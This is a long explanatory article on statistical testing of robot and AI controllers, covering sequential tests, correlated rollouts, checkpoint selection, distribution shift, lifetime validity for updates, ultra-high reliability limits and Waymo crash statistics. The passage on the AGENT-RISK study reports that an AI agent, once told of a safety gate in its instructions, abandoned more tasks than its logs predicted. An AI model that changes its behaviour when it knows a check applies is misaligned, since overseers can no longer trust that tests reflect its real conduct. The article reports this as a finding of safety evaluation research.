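Graded scores can save more trials than a better stopping rule. *Beyond Binary Success* gives robots partial credit for completed steps of a task. On simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 rollouts, sequential tests saved 25 to 35% when they used plain success or failure and about 70% when they used graded scores. On real robots, the savings were 16 to 25% and about 45%. In a vegetable-dumping task, the graded test took 38 trials per policy and STEP took 154. However, a graded test compares average progress, and a policy that gets further on average may not finish the task more often.

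Ranking seven policies involves 21 pairwise comparisons, and dividing the permitted error equally among them means each comparison needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead transfers the error allowance from each settled pair to the undecided pairs, and directs new trials to the policies that are hard to separate. The evaluator can stop at any time, and pairs without enough evidence remain tied. On four policies from a shared robot benchmark, this method took about half as many trials as dividing the error equally.

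The saving varies a great deal. With 20 simulated policies and at most 500 trials each, AnyRank used 9,075 trials and the equal division used 9,220, though AnyRank also settled slightly more pairs. Ties were also common. After 5,106 trials of seven real policies, AnyRank had separated the two weakest from the rest but still ranked the other five as tied. The benchmark's own leaderboard method placed all seven in strict order, but its order after 2,450 trials differed from its order after 5,106.

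None of these verdicts shows that a policy meets a failure limit. In a simulated block-stacking task, STEP correctly picked the better of two policies after 225 trials each, but that policy succeeded only 3% of the time and the other never succeeded. Conversely, two controllers might both fail less than once in a thousand runs, and a comparison could use every allotted trial without separating them, although either would be safe enough to deploy.

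### Certifying a safety margin during operation

Trakas and colleagues apply e-values to a robot that is already moving. A safety filter corrects the robot's commands to keep a margin between it and any obstacle. The margin has to cover the errors in the model that predicts the robot's motion, but an unnecessarily large one slows the robot down. The robot starts with a large fallback margin that is known to be sufficient, while the method runs a bet for each of several smaller margins. When the stake for one of them reaches its target, the method certifies that margin, and the robot may begin to use it.

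These bets don't require independent or identically distributed results, which matters because each correction changes what the robot encounters next. But the certificate means only that the risk of exceeding the margin was below the limit at some earlier step. In an example with simulated share prices, the method certified a loss margin on day 725, and the risk later rose above the limit again. So before the robot uses a certified margin, the controller adds an allowance for how much the risk could have increased since then.

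In simulated runs through a maze, the most refined version used a margin averaging 52% of the fallback and crossed in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The risk of exceeding the margin stayed within the permitted level in every run. Two existing methods that control only the long-run average exceeded that level at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs. However, the permitted level was lenient, at 30% per step, and the result depends on knowing how quickly conditions can change. With the crudest estimate of that rate, the robot kept 97% of its fallback margin and gained almost nothing.

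The robot keeps the larger margin until the evidence for a smaller one is strong enough. A developer with an unproven controller can similarly keep the old controller or a human operator in charge.

### Setting the minimum, the maximum and the "no verdict" outcome

A developer with at most 100 rollouts can plan a few looks at the results, instead of looking once or constantly, and divide the permitted error among them. Berry Consultants' *ICH E20 Draft Explanations and Reactions Group Sequential Designs* describes a drug trial of this kind, with looks after 100, 120 and 140 patients and more later. If the drug has no effect, the chance of a false success is 0.3% at the first look and stays below 2.5% over the whole trial. Most trials of such a drug end early because the results look unpromising, after 123 patients on average.

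For a 5% failure limit, the developer could check the results after rollout 72 and approve the controller if nothing has failed. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass this check 2.5% of the time. If there has been one failure by then, the developer continues to rollout 98 and approves if there have been no more. This adds another 2.5%, bringing that controller's total chance of approval to just under 5%. A second failure at any point ends the test without approval. The table compares this plan with the others, all with a maximum of 100 rollouts.

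| Rule | Approves a controller that fails 1% of the time | Approves one that fails 5% of the time | Can testing continue past 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 rollouts, at most one failure | 76% | 5.0% | No |
| Looks at 72 and 98 | 76% | 5.0% | No |
| Wald's test | 48% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Evenly spread bet | 41% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Landing study's rule | 79% | 7.8% | Only with more false approvals |

The two-look plan does as well as the fixed-length test and takes 76 rollouts on average for the good controller, compared with 85. It is probably the better choice when the maximum number of rollouts is fixed. If more rollouts may become available later, Wald's test or an e-value is safer, because the developer can continue testing without correcting anything.

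The maximum number of runs, like the length of a fixed test, should be large enough to give an acceptable chance of approval. If that takes more runs than the budget allows, it is better to find out before the test starts.

A minimum number of rollouts matters less for error rates. As in the landing study, a minimum of 30 would not delay an approval under any of these rules. It would also do little to prevent hasty rejections under Wald's test, since only about once in 370 tests would the first eight rollouts lead to the rejection of a controller that fails 1% of the time. A better reason to set a minimum is to cover rare conditions. If strong gusts occur in one landing in 20, there is a 2.5% chance that 72 landings will include none, and a reviewer may reasonably want to see a few gusty landings before accepting any verdict.

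The plan should also specify what happens when the rollouts run out without a verdict. Jiang and Yang label this outcome "Continue", even though the evaluator has no rollouts left. It means that the results show neither that the controller meets the limit nor that it exceeds it. In the two-look plan, a controller with two failures in 98 rollouts doesn't pass, but its observed failure rate is only 2%. In a test fixed at 98 rollouts, it would take 10 failures to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 5%. Treating every controller that doesn't pass as over the limit would therefore misclassify many that meet it.

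If the test ends without a verdict, though, the controller must not be approved for deployment. Otherwise a developer could get any controller into service by testing it too little. The plan can allow more rollouts if the rule permits them or the developer has kept part of the error allowance for them. It should not allow the team to discard the results and repeat the same test, because a controller at the limit with a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

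## When rollouts count for less than their number

The calculations so far assume that every rollout is an independent draw from the operating distribution, and that the developer chose the controller before the test and doesn't change it afterwards. Test programmes often break at least one of these assumptions. The number of rollouts then overstates the evidence, so the developer needs more rollouts, different ones or a weaker claim.

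### Rollouts that share a scene, a vehicle or a day

Suppose a team sets up 10 kitchen scenes and runs a robot 10 times in each. If glare from a window confuses the camera in one scene, it will probably do so in most of the runs there, so the tenth run adds little to the first nine. Rollouts can also share a random seed, a day's weather or a test vehicle with a badly aligned sensor. Bunched failures are the usual sign of a shared condition like these, but the team can see them only if it logs the scene, seed, vehicle and day of every rollout.

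Statisticians measure this bunching with the intracluster correlation ρ. It is 0 if runs in the same scene are no more alike than runs in different scenes, and 1 if all the runs in a scene end the same way. For n rollouts in clusters of m, a common guide to the number of independent rollouts they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If outcomes within a scene have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 100 rollouts split evenly across 10 scenes are equivalent to 100/3.7, or about 27, independent rollouts. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes the equivalent of 59 independent rollouts with no failures, so at 10 rollouts per scene the team needs 22 scenes and 220 rollouts. Running the robot more often in the original 10 scenes would never be enough, because those rollouts can't be equivalent to more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent ones.

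Spreading rollouts over more scenes gives more evidence per rollout, but each new scene takes time to set up. If setup takes s minutes and a rollout takes r minutes, the most efficient number of rollouts per scene is about √((s/r)(1 − ρ)/ρ). With s = 20, r = 2 and ρ = 0.3, this is about five. The team would then need 26 scenes and 130 rollouts, which would take 13 hours, compared with almost 22 hours at one rollout per scene.

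Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* uses figures from an Ebola trial that vaccinated people in groups of contacts, with about 80 people per group and a correlation of about 0.05. It calculates that 600 cases of disease would count as about 150, although the formula gives about 120 with those rounded figures.

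The formula is only approximate when failures are rare, because it corrects the variance of an average, whereas a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no failures. For 100 rollouts in 10 scenes with ρ at 0.3, the formula gives the equivalent of 27 independent rollouts. A controller that fails 5% of the time has a 25% chance of completing 27 independent rollouts without a failure. The real chance for the 100 rollouts depends on how the failures cluster, even with ρ fixed at 0.3. If the robot fails a third of the time in about 15% of scenes and never fails elsewhere, the chance is 20%, and the 100 rollouts are worth about 31 independent ones. If 30% of scenes produce 10 identical results and the runs in the others are independent, the chance is only 3%, and the 100 rollouts are worth about 68. The formula is cautious in both cases, provided the team knows ρ.

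If no rollout fails, the correlation ρ can't be estimated, because there are no failures to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three trials in which no child had an adverse event from the treatment, and it reports the upper bound on the risk for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For 200 safe rollouts, 10 in each of 20 scenes, the same method gives an upper bound on the failure probability of 1.5% if ρ = 0, 7.9% if ρ = 0.5 and 13.9% if ρ = 1.

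The cautious choice, ρ = 1, means counting each scene as one rollout. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends something similar for tests without resets, in which each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. It advises treating the whole run as the statistical unit or correcting for the dependence between jobs, and warns that such corrections can be unreliable with few runs. If a developer scores a run as failed when any job in it fails, then 59 independent runs without a failure show that at most 5% of runs fail, and therefore at most 5% of jobs on average, however strongly the jobs depend on each other.

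Testing several policies on the same scenes does not weaken a claim about any one of them, as long as each policy runs only once per scene. It matters when a comparison between policies assumes that their results are independent. In that case, *Beyond Binary Success* suggests picking one policy at random for each scene and ignoring the others' scores there. With 300 scenes and three policies, this leaves about 100 scores per policy.

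### Doubt about independence

An evaluator who isn't sure that the rollouts are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this for software that has run without a failure, using a nuclear plant's protection system as an example. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make Bayesian reliability claims extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure probability may be very likely to pass a long test if the test runs resemble each other.

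A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that a clean record can give less confidence than a record with failures. Suppose a developer assigns a 1% chance to a bug in the random seeds that makes 100 rollouts exact copies of one run, and starts with a uniform prior on the failure probability. If all 100 are safe, the probability of the bug rises to 34%, because identical results are much more likely with the bug than without it. The probability that the controller meets a 5% limit on failures is then only 69%, instead of the 99% the developer would calculate by ignoring the bug. With one failure and 99 successes, the rollouts can't all be copies, and the probability is 96%.

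The same paper finds that doubt about independence sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes makes too much to ignore, depending on the details of the assessment. In the seed example, the developer can easily resolve this doubt by checking whether the starting states differ.

### Testing many checkpoints and deploying one

Suppose 12 checkpoints each fail 5% of the time, and a developer runs each of them 30 times. There is a 94% chance that at least one finishes without a failure, although it is no better than the others. Longer tests have the same problem. Each checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 rollouts without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is 45%.

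Dividing a 5% overall error among the 12 leaves about 0.42% for each checkpoint. The number of failure-free rollouts then rises from 59 to

ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.95) = 106.8

or 107 per checkpoint. A test that allows one failure takes 150.

Jiang and Yang judged their 12 landing checkpoints separately and stopped each test at 100 rollouts, so none could have passed with this correction. Most of the checkpoints landed safely less than 90% of the time and had almost no chance of being falsely approved, so the real risk of a false approval was much lower than if all 12 had been at the limit. But a developer who plans to deploy whichever checkpoint passes can't know that in advance.

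Testing all 12 checkpoints with 107 rollouts each takes 1,284 rollouts. Screening them first and testing only the best one on new rollouts usually takes fewer. For example, screening with 30 rollouts per checkpoint and running a final test of 124, with two failures allowed, takes 484 in total. If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, however, the developer can't test the runner-up with another 5% chance of a false pass.

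If the candidates have a natural order, the developer can test several of them without dividing the error level among them. Haroon and Fleming use this method, called fixed-sequence testing, to choose how many recorded runs to train on. They test selections from strictest to loosest, each at the full error level, and stop at the first that doesn't pass. A robot developer could test speed settings the same way, starting with the slowest and moving to the next only if all 59 new rollouts at the current speed are safe. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But one unlucky failure at a slow speed ends the sequence.

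Haroon and Fleming also show how to judge a procedure that rarely issues certificates. They divide the permitted error by the share of tests that end in a certificate, which gives the largest share of certificates that can be wrong on average. If the permitted error is 10% and half of the tests end in a certificate, that limit is 20%. If only 12% of the tests end in a certificate, the limit is about 83%.

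### Separate bounds and reused test data

Users of published results have to check what the stated confidence covers. Haroon and Fleming state that their guarantee applies to one run of the procedure, not jointly across tasks or random seeds. GS and colleagues correct for the nine noise settings they tried on each policy, but not for a user's choice among their four policies. Correcting for all 36 combinations would raise the upper bound from 1.04% to about 1.1% for the walking robot that passed, and from 3.3% to about 3.4% for the point robot, both still under the 5% limit. With 10,000 rollouts, a correction matters only for controllers close to the limit.

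Selection is harder to correct for when a team tunes a controller on the same rollouts it will use to validate it. If the team learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, 12 attempts on one saved set of scenarios carry the same risk as 12 candidates, and a set of 107 is enough. But teams normally watch the failures and fix them. The next version then suits those scenarios, and the number of attempts no longer indicates how much error has built up. The team can reuse the old scenarios to check that known faults haven't returned, but it needs new ones for the safety claim.

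*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), a study of three simulated controllers, used a pilot of 16 random seeds to settle the definition of failure, then fixed a separate set of 256 seeds before the final evaluation. The researchers verified that none of the 256 had appeared in development or in an earlier confirmation test, and they excluded that earlier test's results from the calculation. The separate pilot took only 16 runs and let them change the definition without biasing the final evaluation.

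### Conditions that differ from the test

A statistical approval covers only the distribution of operating conditions tested. If the controller will face a different mix of conditions, the developer has to know how different that mix can be.

One measure is the total variation ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the failure probability in the tested conditions is p, and the controller still responds in the same way to the same conditions, its failure probability in deployment is at most

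p + ε

More rollouts give a better estimate of p, but they don't reduce ε. If 2% of real landings take place in fog and the tests included none, ε is at least 0.02. To meet a 5% limit with ε = 0.02, the developer must show that p is at most 3%, which takes 99 safe rollouts instead of 59. If ε is 0.05 or more, no number of safe rollouts can support the claim.

Another measure is M, the largest factor by which any condition is more common in deployment than in testing. If gusts occur in 5% of test landings and 15% of real ones, M is 3. If the failure probability in testing is p, the failure probability in deployment is at most M × p. To keep the deployment probability within a limit of p*, the test must therefore meet a limit of p*/M, which takes about M times as many rollouts. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for 95% confidence if none fail.

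| Difference between test and deployment | 5% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 2,995 |
| ε = 0.0005 | 60 | 5,990 |
| ε = 0.02 | 99 | Impossible |
| No condition more than 3 times as common (M = 3) | 179 | 8,986 |

M is the more useful measure for strict limits. Few developers could show that two sets of weather conditions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but some could defend a claim that no condition will be more than three times as common in use as in the test (M = 3). But M can't account for a condition that the tests left out, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

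Both bounds cover the worst case. The sum p + ε allows for a controller that fails every time it meets fog, but a developer can test for this. Fifty safe landings in fog, with no failures, show at 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most 5.8% of foggy landings. If 2% of landings are foggy, fog then adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability, instead of 2.

Separate tests for each condition also protect against a change in the mix of conditions. If a controller has 59 safe landings in clear air, 59 in gusts and 59 in fog, the 5% limit holds for every mixture of the three. The allowed error doesn't have to be divided among the tests, because a controller that is too dangerous in one condition would have to pass that condition's test to be wrongly approved. GS and colleagues need to divide it because they report which settings passed, and one false pass would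 make that list wrong.

A description of the conditions can also leave out a change that matters. GS and colleagues gave their point robot random errors scaled to 10% of the range of its sensors and actions. It failed in 48% of rollouts when the errors were spread evenly over an interval, and in 68% when they followed a bell curve. When only the actions had errors, it failed in about 3% of rollouts with either distribution. A specification of "10% noise" would cover all four cases. After deployment, the operator can log such details and compare them with the test conditions, and may notice a change before any failure reveals it.

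### How much evidence survives an update

Retraining creates a new controller, even if the data and the training method stay the same. GS and colleagues trained each policy once, so their 10,000 rollouts describe that policy and not the training method. Haroon and Fleming repeated their training with five random seeds. On a swimming task with a cost budget of 20, the average cost was 59, with a 95% margin of about ±62, so the result of one run would have been a poor guide to the next.

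Under the strictest rule, every update to the controller resets the rollout count to zero. This is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about how similar two networks are. But a small repair then needs as many rollouts to validate as a new design, so a developer may put off a repair that would make the controller safer.

Some people prefer to give old results partial credit, for example by counting 300 safe rollouts of the previous version as 30 successes in a Bayesian prior. That discount is hard to justify. A record of many past updates, each tested before and after, would help because it would show how much the failure probability tends to change. Without one, the discount is a guess, and the developer has an incentive to give the old results too much credit.

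A more exact approach is to replay each logged episode under the proposed change up to the first step where the system would act differently. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *AGENT-RISK* for AI agents that carry out computer tasks, but the reasoning also applies to other controllers. If no step would differ, the old result stands. If the change would have stopped the episode, its outcome can be worked out from what had already happened and how the operator values a stop. Only episodes that would have continued differently need new runs, which start from a saved copy of the situation at the first differing step.

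If the settled episodes contribute q₀ to the failure probability, and a share s of episodes remains open, the new failure probability is

q = q₀ + s × (failure rate in the open episodes)

Suppose a developer changes only how a landing controller responds to gusts. According to the log, the controller uses this response in 10% of landings, and failures in the other landings contribute one percentage point to the overall failure rate. To keep the overall rate within 5%, the controller can fail in up to 40% of the affected landings. Six reruns of affected landings without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that it meets this limit. This calculation treats the figures from the log as exact, so a real test would need a margin for their uncertainty.

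Zhao and colleagues tried their method on two versions of a safety gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else. One version would have intervened in 14% of their 7,200 logged episodes from an agent without a gate, and the other in 41%. The table shows how often the agent broke the safety policy.

| | Possible range from the log | After rerunning blocked episodes | In live tests |
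|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 24–35% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second gate | 10–45% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The limit was 25%, with a separate minimum for task success. The researchers couldn't decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the first and approved the second, as they would have done on the live results. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably, though the researchers worked out the size of that test afterwards.

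This method saves much less when the agent itself changes. The original model in Zhao and colleagues' test reproduced all 99 logged episodes from the same inputs and seeds, but the model that replaced it reproduced none. A retrained controller would probably do no better, since small differences in its neural network's output can alter the controller's movements from the first step. The method suits changes to a rule around a frozen policy, such as a speed cap or an emergency stop.

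The old logs are reliable only if the agent doesn't react to the change before it takes effect. When the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned more tasks than the logs predicted. The reruns also have to behave like live runs. If the change affects a share s of episodes and the total variation distance between reruns and live runs is γ, the error in the overall failure probability can be as large as s × γ. For a change that affects 40% of episodes and a controller whose failure rate is two percentage points below the limit, γ has to be less than 0.05, or no number of reruns can support the claim.

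### One error allowance for a series of updates

A developer who tests each update separately faces the same selection problem over time. With monthly updates and a 5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one false approval in two years can reach 71%.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a method called Dejavu that limits this chance over an unlimited series of updates. It divides one lifetime allowance α into shares

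α/2, α/6, α/12, …, α/((k + 1)(k + 2)), …

where k starts at 0. The shares add up to α however long the series continues. Stricter tests for later updates are affordable because the number of rollouts grows only with the logarithm of the share. If a developer used these shares for zero-failure tests of a 5% limit, with α = 5% and fresh rollouts for each version, the first version would need 72 safe rollouts, the tenth 151 and the hundredth 239.

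Dejavu improves on this simple division in two ways. First, after a candidate passes, its error share goes to later tests. The share can be reused because approving a safe candidate is not an error, and approving an unsafe one has already broken the lifetime guarantee, which later errors can't break again. Second, after a refusal, the method can test the next candidate on the data already collected. This is valid because the method fixes the error shares before collecting the data, and nobody may use the data or the earlier verdicts to design the candidate.

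The method tests each candidate before it acts in the real environment. A policy already known to be safe stays in operation while the developer trains a replacement in simulation. Dejavu then estimates the replacement's cost from recordings of the current policy. At each step i it calculates a weight wᵢ, the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action divided by the probability that the old one would. The weighted cost of a recorded run is

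c₀w₀ + γc₁w₀w₁ + γ²c₂w₀w₁w₂ + …

where cₜ is the safety cost at step t and γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. Actions that the new policy favours count for more, so the average over many recordings equals the new policy's expected cost. An anytime-valid upper bound on that average decides when the replacement may take over. A poor simulator makes candidates less likely to pass quickly, but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

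The weights are also the method's main difficulty. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the current one to choose each of the 100 actions recorded in a run, that run's weight is about 130, and a few such runs can dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights and train new policies to stay close to the current one. When a weight exceeds the cap, the estimated cost comes out too low, which makes the new policy look safer than it is. The method can't assess actions that the current policy never takes, so it suits gradual changes better than a new design.

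Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs per task and deliberately over-optimistic training simulators. They allowed a 7.5% chance of ever approving an unsafe update, plus a 2.5% chance that the first policy was unsafe. Dejavu stayed within this allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method that also tests candidates on recorded data was safe but hardly improved its policy. The method that earned the most reward updated its policy directly in the target environment and often exceeded the cost limit.

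The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulators. The guarantee concerns average discounted cost, so it doesn't limit how often single episodes go over budget. It also assumes independent runs and an environment that doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously without resets while their dynamics change, and leave those systems to future work. They say the method's main limitation is the amount of data it needs.

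## Reliability levels that testing alone cannot reach

A stricter failure limit can multiply the number of rollouts needed by millions, while correcting for shared scenes or repeated updates may multiply it by three or four. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one copy of the system 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel 342 years.

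Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, though it may look unreasonably strict. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

### Testing software to one failure in a billion hours

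In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center assume that a program receives K inputs an hour and that each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then about 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ.

The example requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The table gives the average wait for the first failure of a system that exactly meets this requirement.

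| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these waits are too short for a good test, because a zero-failure test of the same requirement at 95% confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to make more than 10 copies. Copying a neural network costs almost nothing, but testing each copy requires an aircraft or something that behaves exactly like one.

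Testing takes much less time for software that seldom has to act. If a system receives one input a day in service and a tester can try ten a second, testing to the same requirement takes only 1.3 years. A flight controller already receives about ten inputs a second in service, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

Developers who fix faults as they find them can extrapolate from the improvement, but reaching the required reliability may still take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli did this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause an error only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years.

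The returns from testing diminish because frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a real command and control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. That risk is probably greater for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one response can change many others.

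Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, each version fails about every 12 days, but the system fails about once in 100 million hours.

If the versions do not fail independently, the same figures for the single versions are consistent with a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the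 next one fail. Neural networks trained on similar data would probably share weaknesses in the same way.

A developer also can't confirm that the versions fail independently with any feasible amount of testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

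### What a failure-free run promises

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should expect from a program that has just run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ and that the test resembles real use. They also assume that the observer starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After the test, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives

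P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 without a failure is 91%. The chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. A failure-free run of any length gives even odds of surviving a second run of the same length, so an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

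With a uniform prior on the failure probability, a controller that has completed n rollouts safely has a (n + 1)/(2n + 1) chance of completing the next n safely too. For 100 rollouts, that chance is 50.2%. This is compatible with the 95% confidence bound of 3% on the failure probability after 100 safe rollouts, because a controller that fails in 0.7% of rollouts is well within that bound and still has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 100.

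Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting belief is unrealistic. They argue that other ways of representing ignorance would change the answer somewhat but couldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the evidence and the requirement.

### Requiring less of the software

Butler and Finelli see two options when a reliability requirement is too high to test, and they like neither. Engineers can lower the requirement to a level they can test, or they can stop trying to show by experiment that the system meets it.

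Civil aviation's software guidance, DO-178, sets no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because its writers found no method of estimating that probability trustworthy enough. It instead prescribes development practices and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest integrity level, while another part notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

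Britain's nuclear industry took the first course. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is difficult but possible.

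A developer can add a simple device, separate from the learned controller, that stops the machine when it comes too close to something. The controller then needs only moderate reliability, as long as the device works when the controller fails. If they share a camera, fog may disable both.

### Matching human drivers

Road traffic has a looser standard than aviation because human drivers have so many accidents. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is about 3 deaths per 10 million hours, about 300 times the aviation limit.

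*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to meet even this standard. It first applies the zero-failure formula to miles. It then calculates how many miles the cars would need for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that their rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower.

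| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion in about 500. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it, which would take almost 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving can't establish the safety of driverless cars, at least for deaths and injuries, before the public starts using them.

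The estimate of 11 billion miles is slightly low because its formula uses the variation expected at the lower death rate throughout. Using the larger variation at the human rate where it applies raises the estimate to about 13 billion. Much safer cars would need far fewer miles. By an exact calculation, cars with half the human death rate have an 80% chance of passing after about 1.8 billion miles, with up to 12 deaths allowed. Cars with a fifth of the human rate need about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

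The fatality rate for human driving can also change during such a long test. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A driverless car that matched the 1994 rate would have been well above the human rate by 2013.

### Driverless fleets in 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 50 million of those came in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, the fleet would take more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would take about six years.

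The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and the comparison group was 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years (Carrier Management, 2026). The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

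Waymo's own analysis of injuries covers more miles. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Clubic puts the reduction in these more serious crashes at 55. These figures imply the approximate counts below. The last column gives the smallest reduction compatible with the results at 95% confidence, assuming the human rate is exact.

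| Type of crash | Miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 61% |
| With an injury | 271 million | 185 | 1,030 | 80% |
| With a serious injury or worse | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 87% |

Chance therefore can't explain the difference in any of these categories, but the distance is too short to rule it out for deaths. At the 2013 human rate, the same distance would produce only about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate, and one death would raise it to 1.75. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries probably cause fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from injury crashes to fatal ones.

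Smaller samples support even weaker claims about serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a car no safer than a human driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

The choice of human benchmark now creates more uncertainty about injury crashes than chance does. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate by 32% because people don't report every minor crash, according to Clubic. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. A fairer comparison might narrow the gap further. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so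 the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The average driver is still the right comparison for deciding whether to replace the traffic now on the road, but not for choosing between a driverless car and a new car with good brakes.

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a smaller, peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles that also found a reduction, with 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. But all of this evidence comes from particular roads, because the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Results also vary between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction in the IIHS study was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers.

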